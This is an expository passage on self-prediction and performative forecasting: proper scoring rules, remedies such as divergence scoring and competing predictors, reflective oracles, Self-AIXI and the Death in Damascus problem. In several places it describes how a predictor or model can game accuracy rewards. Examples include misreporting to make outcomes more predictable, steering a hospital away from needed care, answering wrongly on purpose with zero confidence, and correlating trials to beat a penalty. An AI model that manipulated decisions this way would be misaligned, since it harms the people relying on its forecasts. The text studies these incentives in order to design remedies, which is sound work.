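Every strictly proper rule has the same basic shape. Let G(p) be the expected score of a report p that is true. Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard result, by which the expected score of a report p when the true probability is q can be written as

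G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is strictly convex and g is its slope. In a graph of G, this is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line lies below the curve everywhere else, so a forecaster who faces a fixed q does best with p = q. But a strictly convex curve also has its highest point at one of its ends, so true reports of near-certain outcomes score better than true reports of some uncertain ones. The property that makes the rule honest for weather forecasts also gives a self-predicting agent something to gain from predictability.

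For two options and smooth functions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

If the report is true, the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or g is zero there, which happens only at p = 1/2 for the quadratic and logarithmic rules. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of options. For a response function drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, with probability 1 no interior fixed point (one where every option has a probability above zero and below one) is optimal. Consistent reports of certainty can still be optimal.

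Even when there is only one fixed point, a reward for accuracy can favour an untrue report. Their proof starts from the response f(p) = p, where every report comes true, as in the case of Bob and the chasm. Because G is strictly convex, some other true report scores better than any given p\*. If the response is then changed to pull very slightly towards p\*, p\* becomes the only consistent report. The other report is now slightly false but still scores better. For example, suppose p\* is 0.5 and the slope is 0.9. An agent that reports it is certain to pick A does so 95% of the time, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.05. The true report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25.

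The formula for the error also limits how large the error of a best-scoring report can be. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the error under the quadratic rule is at most L times the report's distance from 1/2, so it never exceeds L/2. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.22L. If L is below 1, dividing these limits by 1 − L gives upper bounds on the report's distance from the fixed point.

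That second bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and an example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows why. The agent's probability of choosing A rises with the report at a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, then stays there. The only fixed point is 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, however, the best report is 0, after which the agent picks A 2.4% of the time. This report is accurate enough for someone who only wants to know how the agent will behave after the announcement. But it is 80 percentage points from the only exactly true report, and it makes A very unlikely when a report of 0.8 would have made it probable.

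They also ran simulations with straight-line responses and the quadratic rule. For two options, the error matched the theoretical limit at slopes up to 1/2 and fell at steeper slopes, because a steeper response brings the actual probability closer to whatever the agent reports. The largest error was 25 points, at a slope of 1/2.

The simulation for five options used 1,000 random responses and produced results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the middle half of the cases lay between 0.04 and 0.14. These are Euclidean distances, the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each option. The best-scoring report was on average 0.15 from the fixed point. Errors tended to be larger when the report had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from equal probabilities (0.41). Because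 the random responses were generated by a mathematical procedure, the averages are weak evidence of how often real agents would misreport by this much.

### Two options and more than two

With two options, a designer who knows how strongly the agent can respond can make the error as small as desired. The error is f′(p) times g(p)/g′(p), so the designer needs a rule whose slope g is small compared with its own rate of increase. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential, g(p) = e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K at every p. The score is

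- e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the agent picks A,
- e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it picks B.

The error is then at most L/K. In the example with p\* = 0.6 and α = 0.2, setting K = 20 reduces the error to one percentage point. The agent reports 0.6125 and picks A with probability 0.6025.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 20, the penalty for a small misreport is about 22,000 times larger near 75% than near 25%. A person paid this way would have far less money at stake at low probabilities than at high ones, and a model trained this way might learn very little about the low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this fault, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

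The exponential rule also favours some consistent reports over others. True reports of high probabilities score best, so in the bank-run example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a newspaper scored this way would announce a figure near 90%. If the designer swapped the two outcomes in the formula, the newspaper would announce a figure near 10%. By choosing the formula, the designer also chooses whether a run is likely, perhaps without meaning to.

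With three or more options, no proper scoring rule can guarantee a true report. For any limit L on the agent's responsiveness, there is some error that no scoring rule can rule out, and when L is small, this error shrinks only in proportion to L.

G can be pictured as height above the triangle of possible reports, with contour lines joining true reports that have the same score. In their proof, Oesterheld and colleagues take a nearly straight stretch of contour and construct a response in which moving the report along it moves the actual probabilities uphill, towards more predictable choices. The misreport lowers the score only a little because it runs sideways to the slope of G, while the change in the probabilities runs straight up the slope and raises the score. Changing G only moves the contours, and the same construction works on the new ones. A steeper penalty can always stop the agent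 from misreporting when there are only two options, because there is then no sideways direction.

### When the agent controls the choice as well

So far the agent has used its report to influence a choice that follows a fixed response function. This fits a system with separate parts, or a person whose resolutions only partly control their habits. An agent that controls both the report and the choice has a better strategy. In the 0.633 example, it would prefer to pick A with probability 0.607 and report 0.607, which would make the choice more predictable without the error.

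Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, analysed such an agent. In their example, a worker will photograph a place the next day and announces beforehand how likely she is to go by day or by night. Her reward depends on the announcement and on what she does. They prove that if the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, her best announcement is true, and she has no reason to depart from her plan the next day. The best announcement is true because, under such a rule, announcing any plan truthfully earns more than announcing it falsely, so a false announcement can't be part of the best combination of plan and announcement. They also prove that any other reward fails to guarantee both results for some agent.

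But the reward changes her plan. Suppose the weather will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1. She values a daytime photograph at 10 in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, and a night photograph at 0, 5 and 8 in the same conditions. Without a reward, she goes by day in sun and by night in rain, and has no preference under cloud. The reward follows the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper. It equals the maximum reward times the probability she announced for what she did, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared announced probabilities.

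With a maximum reward of 5, she does best to go by day when it is cloudy, and she truthfully announces 90% for daytime. With a maximum of 10, she announces 100% and goes by day even in the rain, although a daytime photograph in the rain is worth 0 to her and a night photograph is worth 8. Her announcement is perfectly accurate, but it no longer describes what she would have done without the reward.

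Rewarding accuracy causes a problem for anyone who wants to measure a mixed strategy. Oka and colleagues show that under such a reward, an agent never does better by tossing a coin than by fixing one action for each kind of weather. If there is no weather to respond to, the agent picks one option and predicts it with certainty. An agent that is 50/50 between two equally good options therefore stops randomizing for even a tiny reward. A small reward does less harm to an agent with firm preferences, because the value the agent gives up cannot exceed the maximum reward.

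Language-model training now includes rewards of this kind, though for a different sort of prediction. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions and then state its confidence that the answer was right. The stated number comes after the answer, so it can't change that answer, but the training shapes both. With a quadratic reward alone, the model could answer wrongly on purpose, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. They therefore add 1 for a correct answer. If an answer is right with probability r and the model states r, its expected reward is

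r − r(1 − r) = r²,

which rises with r, so the model does best with the answer most likely to be right.

The same addition fails with the logarithmic rule. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, gets 0.5 − 0.69 on average, or about −0.19. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for suitably scaled bounded rules, but the logarithmic rule is unbounded. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same quadratic reward by averaging over all the levels of risk that a user might accept.

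On a set of questions that require combining several documents, the combined reward left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 62.1% against 63.0% for ordinary training. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.03. So a reward for accurate self-assessment can work well in practice. It helps that one way for the model to be predictable is to be reliably right, which is what the trainers want. When an agent is choosing freely between A and B, neither option is correct, so there is no equivalent of the extra point for a correct answer to stop the reward from changing the choice.

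### Scoring the error alone

Boeken and colleagues show that the problem remains with conditional forecasts. Even when correct forecasts exist, a forecaster may score better by lying. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a good outcome has probability 0.5 under policy 0 and 0.25 under policy 1, and officials choose the policy with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected quadratic score of −0.25. One who reports 0.2 for policy 0 leads the officials to choose policy 1, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected score rises to about −0.19.

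Even the forecast for the policy that people adopt can be false. In *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) gives a case with the same probabilities, in which any forecast close to the truth leads people to adopt policy 0. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for both policies, they adopt policy 1 instead. The error of 0.15 lowers the score by 0.0225, but the outcome under policy 1 is so much easier to predict that the score is still −0.21.

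By the general theorem, a scoring rule can't guarantee correct forecasts if a wrong forecast of an easy outcome sometimes scores better than a true forecast of a hard one. This applies to the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The theorem assumes that the designer knows little about how policies follow from forecasts and that policy can change abruptly. The exponential rule avoids this result only when there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome can respond.

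Their remedy is to score the divergence, which is the amount by which a forecast scores worse than the true probabilities would have. For the quadratic rule and a single forecast, the divergence is (p − f(p))². This leaves out the variance term, so a report no longer scores better for making the choice more predictable. The divergence is zero for every true report and positive otherwise.

The person paying doesn't know f(p) but can estimate the divergence from repeated choices made after the same report. If the agent picks A in a share a of n independent trials, the penalty is

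(a − p)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

The penalty averages exactly (p − f(p))² for any n of at least 2. With two trials, it is the product of the two errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where y is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the 0.633 example, this product averages 0.0007 if the agent reports 0.633 and zero if it reports 0.6, so the agent does best with the true report, 0.6. A single penalty is very noisy, but this doesn't matter to an agent that maximizes its average score.

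This remedy seems to suit a language model that predicts its own choice, because an engineer can restore the context, including the report, and draw the choice twice with fresh random numbers. A person would remember the first trial, so the second would be a different situation. The remedy also helps when the agent controls its choice, because the remedy offers no extra reward for being predictable. The worker with the camera could announce her true plan, including the part about rain, without losing anything.

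The trials must be independent, however, and an agent that controls its choices might correlate them. If it reports 50% and then picks A in one trial and B in the other, the product of the errors is −0.25, a better result than any honest agent can expect. To prevent this, the engineer has to keep the agent from telling the trials apart or sharing random numbers between them. Scoring the divergence also doesn't determine which consistent report the agent should give when there are several, since they all get the same perfect score. If the agent has no consistent report, the scoring can only favour the least false report.

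Boeken and colleagues offer another solution for forecasts that guide a decision. The forecaster receives the decision-maker's utility, plus an accuracy reward too small to outweigh the difference in utility between any two actions. The forecaster then wants the best action taken and, given that, an accurate forecast of its result. For a self-predicting agent, this would mean keeping the accuracy reward below the difference in value between its options. The reward then couldn't override a strong preference, but it could still sway an agent that randomizes because it is indifferent, since the difference in value is zero.

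### Competition between predictors

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the reward for predictability by making predictors compete. Two or more predictors each forecast the result of every available action, and a separate decision-maker chooses which action to take. A predictor's final score is its accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of its rivals. If the chosen action has a more predictable result, every predictor's accuracy score rises, but the differences between them stay the same.

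Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single predictor scored on accuracy would report exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and probably dies. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't fix this. The predictor can truthfully report 90% without extra care and falsely report an even higher figure with it. Nobody will test the false figure, because the patient won't get extra care.

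Suppose a second predictor honestly reports 20% with extra care. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment, so it gives the care. If the first predictor reported 95%, its expected squared error is 0.56 larger than the honest predictor's, so it loses. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are true. Forecasts for the other actions may be false, but not so false that a rival could gain by exposing them. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all actions alike, and likewise all outcomes and all predictors, only zero-sum rules of this form achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

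The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. An experiment relaxed this assumption slightly. A neural network forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and its training took into account the effect of its forecasts on a simulated decision-maker. Without competition, the network became more accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the network competed against a copy of itself, both kinds of accuracy rose. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network's forecasts also removed manipulation that the network had already learned, and did so faster than training in which the forecasts had no influence on the decision. The environment was artificial, and the decision-maker was always separate from the network.

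A self-predicting agent lacks that separation. Suppose the agent reports p, a rival who knows f forecasts the same choice at the same time, and only the agent's report enters the context. With p\* = 0.6 and α = 0.2, competition still favours the true report. If the rival forecasts 0.6 and the agent reports 0.633, the probability becomes 0.607, which is closer to the rival's forecast, so the agent loses. But with a steep response, the agent can gain by making its rival wrong. If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p and the rival forecasts the consistent 0.5, the agent can report 1 and pick A with probability 0.9. The agent's error is 0.1 and the rival's is 0.4. When f is a straight line, the true report is an equilibrium for slopes between 0 and 1/2, but not for slopes above 1/2.

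An agent that fully controls its choice can win without a steep response. It can pick the option its rival thinks less likely, report that choice truthfully, and win whenever the rival fails to foresee it. Hudson's mechanism would therefore need predictors that don't make the choice themselves. For example, two copies of a language model could forecast what a third copy will do under each of several written plans, while an engineer picks the plan. The third copy could not be rewarded for the accuracy of the forecasts, since that would give it a reason to help or hinder one of the forecasters.

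## Programs that can ask about their own output probabilities

In the examples so far, someone had to measure or estimate the response function f to find a consistent report. A computer program might not need to, because it can contain a complete copy of its own code and could run that copy to see what it is going to do.

A program can sometimes sample from its own output distribution by running a fresh copy of itself. One such program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs a fresh copy and repeats the copy's output. If it outputs 1 with probability q, then q = 0.2 + 0.5q, so q = 0.4. This program implements the invented example from the first section. It finishes after two rounds on average, and it outputs 1 with the consistent probability without anyone solving the equation.

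A program that always runs a copy of itself and outputs the opposite of the copy's answer never outputs anything, because each copy waits for another copy. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation also never finish, for the same reason.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the endless loop with an idealized device. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step, even if no program could work out the answers. (The AI oracles of earlier sections are a different thing.) A question to a reflective oracle names a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may itself consult the same oracle, and may even ask about M. If M always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

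- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Each call gets a fresh random answer, even when a program repeats a question.

A program can use yes-or-no answers to find a probability by bisection, asking first about 1/2 and then about 1/4 or 3/4. It can do this for its own output probabilities without looping because it doesn't simulate anything.

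### The program that does the opposite

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The program then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so that answer would be false. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would also be false.

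Suppose the oracle says yes with probability a. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the rules require the oracle always to say yes, so a would have to be 1. If a is above 1/2, the rules require a to be 0. So a must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case where the oracle may answer at random. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip.

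The role of the random answer is clearer on a graph with the program's probability of outputting 1 on the horizontal axis and the oracle's probability of saying yes on the vertical axis. The first two rules give a step, at height 0 to the left of 1/2 and height 1 to the right. The program's behaviour gives a straight line that falls from height 1 to height 0 and passes through the gap in the step. The third rule fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses at height 1/2. Applying Kakutani's theorem to the goalkeeper fills the gap in the same way, because the goalkeeper accepts any probability when indifferent.

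For other programs, the coin may be biased. If a program asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 0.7, then outputs 0 on a yes and 1 on a no, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.3 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. If a program asks twice whether that probability is above 1/2 and outputs 1 only when both answers are no, then (1 − a)² must equal 1/2, where a is the probability that the oracle answers yes, so a is about 0.29.

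A reflective oracle doesn't quite solve the problem of the threshold agent, which picks A only after a report below 1/2 and has no consistent report. Suppose a program uses the oracle to estimate its own probability of outputting 1, and then outputs 1 only if the estimate is below 1/2. It first asks whether the probability is above 1/2, and the oracle answers at random. If the answer is yes, all the later answers are no and the estimate ends up just above 1/2; if it is no, all the later answers are yes and the estimate ends up just below. Either estimate is very close to the program's probability of outputting 1 before the oracle answered. But once the program has the estimate, its output is certain, so the estimate is off by about 50 percentage points as a forecast of that output. Perdomo's randomized forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 had the same weakness. A reflective oracle makes self-predictions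 true on average over its own random answers, which is a weaker condition than f(p) = p.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can follow the rules for every program at once, even though each answer can affect the programs that other questions are about. They describe the oracle and the programs with two infinite tables. The first lists the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question. The second lists each program's probability of outputting 1, counting a partly run program as a separate program.

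Any pair of tables, right or wrong, can be corrected by one step:

- For each question, look up the program's probability in the second table. Set the probability of a yes to 1 if that figure is above the threshold, to 0 if it is below, and to anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- For each program, look at its next step. If the program stops there, its probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it does an ordinary calculation, copy the entry for the state it reaches. If it flips a coin or asks the oracle, average the entries for the possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities or by the first table.

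Ties allow more than one answer, so each pair of tables leads to a set of acceptable new pairs. A pair that belongs to its own set describes a reflective oracle, and such a pair exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. All entries lie between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs form a convex, compact set. The set of acceptable new pairs is never empty, and it is convex because a tie allows any value from 0 to 1. The map from each pair to its set also has a closed graph. If a sequence of tables gives a program probabilities that approach a number above p, those probabilities eventually stay above p, so the new answers are all yes from that point on, and so is their limit.

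The tables also cover programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle may then behave as if the probability of 1 were any number from 0.3 to 0.5, in effect dividing the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

The proof resembles the standard proof that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show that reflective oracles and Nash equilibria are closely linked. Suppose an agent chooses between actions 1 and 0, with expected utilities u₁ and u₀ on a scale from 0 to 1. It can write a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2 and ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better. When several agents choose this way, they play a Nash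 equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that leads to it.

If the goalkeeper and the striker both choose like this, each ends up playing a mixed strategy, picking a side at random. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program contains an instruction to randomize. Each program only asks the oracle which side is better, and for both players the two sides turn out to be equally good.

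### Why a computer can only approach the answers

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle can be computed in the limit. This means that an ordinary program can print a provisional probability for each question and keep revising it, and the revisions converge to the oracle's probability. But nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is.

The program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it looks for a table of answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests a table by running the programs that the questions are about for k steps each, and rejects the table if those runs already contradict it. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it at the next stage. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table. Since a reflective oracle exists, there is an endless chain of tables that pass. Each stage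 also has only finitely many tables, so the program returns to each stage finitely often and eventually settles on a table for it. These tables converge to a reflective oracle.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, the program that does the opposite could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes to within 1/3, instead of asking it. This calculation is deterministic, so the program would always output the same digit. The oracle would then have to answer yes with probability 1 or 0, and an estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to tell which. The program would output the opposite, making the oracle's answer false.

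A reflective oracle is not enough to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary program can do this for every case. Suppose we write a new program that runs X and outputs 1 if X stops, then ask the oracle whether the new program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If X stops, the oracle answers yes. But if X runs forever, the new program outputs nothing, and the oracle may treat the missing probability as if it were the probability of a 1 and answer yes again, so a yes doesn't show that X stops.

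Leike and colleagues show that no cleverer method of solving the halting problem works with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with the oracle that can be computed in the limit. A program using that method could tell when the oracle's provisional figures had settled to within 1/3, and so could calculate the oracle's answers. This would lead to the same contradiction as before.

### The grain of truth

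Reflective oracles matter for agents that have to learn to predict themselves. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and a prior probability for each. It forecasts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The agent has a grain of truth if its list includes the true world with a prior probability above zero.

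An agent with a grain of truth can't go on making large errors. Suppose it gives the true hypothesis a prior of 1/1000. The probability it assigns to any sequence of events is then at least a thousandth of the true probability, so its total expected loss under the logarithmic scoring rule exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log 1000, or about 6.9. For yes-or-no events, this limits the expected sum of squared errors in its probabilities to about 3.5. The expected number of times it is off by ten percentage points or more is therefore at most about 345, however long it runs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a classic theorem with the stronger conclusion that, with probability 1, the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the world isn't stable and contains other agents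 that are learning too.

The condition is hard to meet when the agent is part of the world it predicts. Its actions depend on its forecasts, which depend on its list of hypotheses, so the true hypothesis has to describe an agent that uses the same list. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, adding it changes the forecasts, which may change the agent's actions and make the added hypothesis false. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for two agents that predict each other, and conclude that the list itself has to be a kind of fixed point.

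AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a program could simulate given unlimited time. No program can simulate AIXI itself this way, so AIXI doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. Leike and colleagues solve this problem by considering all the programs that may consult a fixed reflective oracle. They show that the Bayesian forecaster for these programs is itself one of them, and so is an agent that acts optimally on its forecasts.

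### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans its whole future at every step. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead. It keeps one list of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it acts. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Similarly, a chess player might judge a move by imagining how they would probably play on, without working out the best play.

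Each choice improves a little on the behaviour the agent predicted. Its record consists of such choices, so it can learn to predict further improvements. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies, but they didn't construct such a list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) constructed one with a reflective oracle in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time. Wyeth and colleagues noted that the convergence argument also needs a technical condition about situations the agent's own policy doesn't lead to. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of lists.

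Self-AIXI always takes the action it rates highest, so one action has probability 1 unless there is a tie. If its self-model is accurate, it should therefore predict most of its own actions with near certainty. In a tie, an action's probability can be strictly between 0 and 1, and the oracle's random answers determine which action Self-AIXI takes.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues propose "embedded Bayesian agents", which use a single set of hypotheses for both. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent's actions and observations together, so the agent's own actions are evidence about everything else.

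For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, the agent and its partner each pick A 90% of the time, and in the second, each picks A 10% of the time. The agent predicts a 50% chance that it will pick A and a 50% chance that its partner will. If it then picks A, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and its forecast for the partner rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. With separate lists, the forecast for the partner would have stayed at 50%. Raising the forecast is reasonable if, for instance, the two agents are copies of the same program. Whether an agent should also choose its actions for the sake of such evidence is a question for decision theory.

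An embedded agent compares its options by working out what it would expect to observe after each action. It can't do this for an action it is certain not to take, because the conditional probability is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history and action a probability above zero. They show that reflective oracles can give these agents a grain of truth as well. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use.

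An agent can predict itself correctly and still act badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and so wins only a third of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But its prior assigns high probability to a world where playing tails even once ends all future reward, so it never tries. Its forecasts of what actually happens can still be perfect, because convergence applies only to the path the agent takes. The same is true of the runner who never answers 80%.

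Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. Every so often, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Such agents approach a Nash equilibrium even if they don't know the game at the start. Wyeth and colleagues prove that ordinary Bayesian players also come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if the game repeats and all players know their own payoffs and see every move.

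### Hypotheses that copy the forecaster

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a forecaster that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s but takes no actions. Its hypotheses are again all the programs that may consult a given reflective oracle, including the forecaster itself. One benefit is that a hypothesis can refer to the forecaster's own forecasts.

Suppose that every second digit repeats the one before it, while an opponent who has seen the forecasts chooses the others. The standard ideal forecaster, named after Ray Solomonoff, can fail to learn this rule. Kusum's hypotheses include one that predicts the repetition wherever the rule applies and copies the forecaster everywhere else. The forecaster's total loss can therefore exceed this hypothesis's loss by at most a fixed amount. The two losses are equal on the opponent's digits, so any difference comes from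 the repeated digits. The forecaster's errors on those digits must shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does.

Kusum also proves that the forecaster is calibrated on every sequence, in a smoothed sense close to Foster and Hart's. On the sequence that a threshold agent would produce, calibration forces the forecasts towards 1/2 without making any single forecast accurate.

### Many oracles and limited time

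The rules for reflective oracles often allow more than one answer. For example, a program might ask whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The rules allow the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or flip a fair coin. Each option is a different fixed point, so choosing an oracle means choosing one of them. Programs that never stop leave even more freedom. Wyeth and colleagues observe that any probability distribution over sequences can be computed with the help of some reflective oracle.

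Agents that predict one another therefore have to share an oracle, or their predictions may be inconsistent. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify when the agents are people. They think it makes more sense for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. I agree, but such an agent still needs a way to choose its oracle.

Computing time is the more practical obstacle. At stage ten of the search by Leike and colleagues, there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, and they cover only ten questions. A real program that predicts itself has to use a method that takes less computing time. It might run a copy of itself, which runs another copy, and so on to a fixed depth, where the last copy uses a guess. This is repeated prediction inside the program, so it works well for the program at the start of this section but not for the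 program that does the opposite, because each extra level reverses the result.

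## Decision problems in which the best choice depends on predicting oneself

An agent's prediction of its own choice can also change which option is best for it. This happens when something the agent cares about depends on a forecast of its behaviour. For example, an enemy who knows the agent's habits may wait where they expect the agent to go. If the agent thinks it will probably go to a certain place, it has reason to believe the enemy is waiting there, and so reason to go somewhere else.

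### Death in Damascus

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper retold an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and promises to come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book based on very reliable predictions made weeks earlier, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

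The same paper introduced causal decision theory, which values each option by its expected effects. The man can't change the entry in the book, so under this theory he should weigh the possible entries by his credence (degree of belief) in each. But the entry is a prediction of his journey, so his credence in each possible entry depends on what he thinks he will do.

Suppose the predictions are perfect, survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 0.2. If the man's credence in going to Aleppo is a, his credence that Death will be there is also a. His options are then worth

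- a if he stays in Damascus, because he survives if Death is in Aleppo,
- (1 − a) − 0.2 = 0.8 − a if he goes to Aleppo.

The two are equal when a = 0.4. Below 0.4 he prefers Aleppo, and above it he prefers Damascus, because Damascus looks better the more sure he is of going to Aleppo. If he always did whatever looked best, he would be a threshold agent, and being certain of going to either city would lead him to choose the other.

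The instability can arise even if the book is sometimes wrong. If the book is right with probability r whichever city he is in, the options are equally good when a = (r − 0.6)/(2r − 1), which is 0.375 for r = 0.9. If r is between 0.5 and 0.6, the evidence from his own plans is too weak to outweigh the cost of the journey, and he should stay.

### Deliberation that adjusts a belief

In work from the 1980s and a 1990 book, Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent raises its credence that it will choose the option that looks best, but not to certainty. It then adjusts its other beliefs to match and compares the options again. The process stops at a deliberational equilibrium, where the comparison gives the agent no reason to change its credences.

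A simple rule of this kind changes a by k times the advantage of Aleppo, which is 0.8 − 2a. The outcome depends on the step size k:

| Round | k = 1/4 | k = 3/4 | k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.363 | 0.100 |

With k = 1/4, the new credence is 0.2 + 0.5a, so the man's beliefs follow the same path as the repeated reports in the invented example and approach 0.4. With k = 3/4 they overshoot but converge, and with k = 1 they alternate forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that continuous adjustment reaches the equilibrium in this problem without oscillating, while adjustment in separate steps may need the steps to shrink.

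Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to reach the equilibrium before acting. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) discusses an example from Andy Egan in which Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pushing is worth 0. He gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so pushing has an expected value of 8.9. But he thinks 90% of people who would push are psychopaths, so once he is sure he will push, the expected value falls to −89 and he regrets his decision before carrying it out. If he thinks no one who refrains is a psychopath, the equilibrium is a credence of about 10% that he will push.

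Egan used such cases to object that causal decision theory recommends an act the agent confidently expects to turn out worse. Armendt replies that the theory recommends pushing only while Johnny holds his first beliefs. On this view, each recommendation is right for the beliefs the agent holds at the time, and an agent who runs out of time may act on the latest one.

Arntzenius holds instead that a rational agent's credences must be in equilibrium at the end of deliberation. In 2012, James Joyce reached a similar conclusion from the principle that an agent should use all freely available relevant information. Each change of mind gives the man more of this information about what the book probably says, so he should keep deliberating until there is none left. Armendt accepts that this is good advice but points out that thinking takes time and effort. The three accounts differ little in practice,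 because on all of them an agent who reaches equilibrium faces a tie.

### A state of belief or an act to perform

At the equilibrium, the man has a credence of 0.4 that he will go to Aleppo, and he is indifferent between the two cities. He still has to go to one of them, and the theory so far doesn't determine which.

William Harper proposed in 1986 that the man perform a mixed act, such as letting a random device choose. In the original story, where the journey costs nothing, a 50-50 mixture is "ratifiable", but choosing either city outright is not. An act is ratifiable if it still looks as good as any alternative once he has decided on it.

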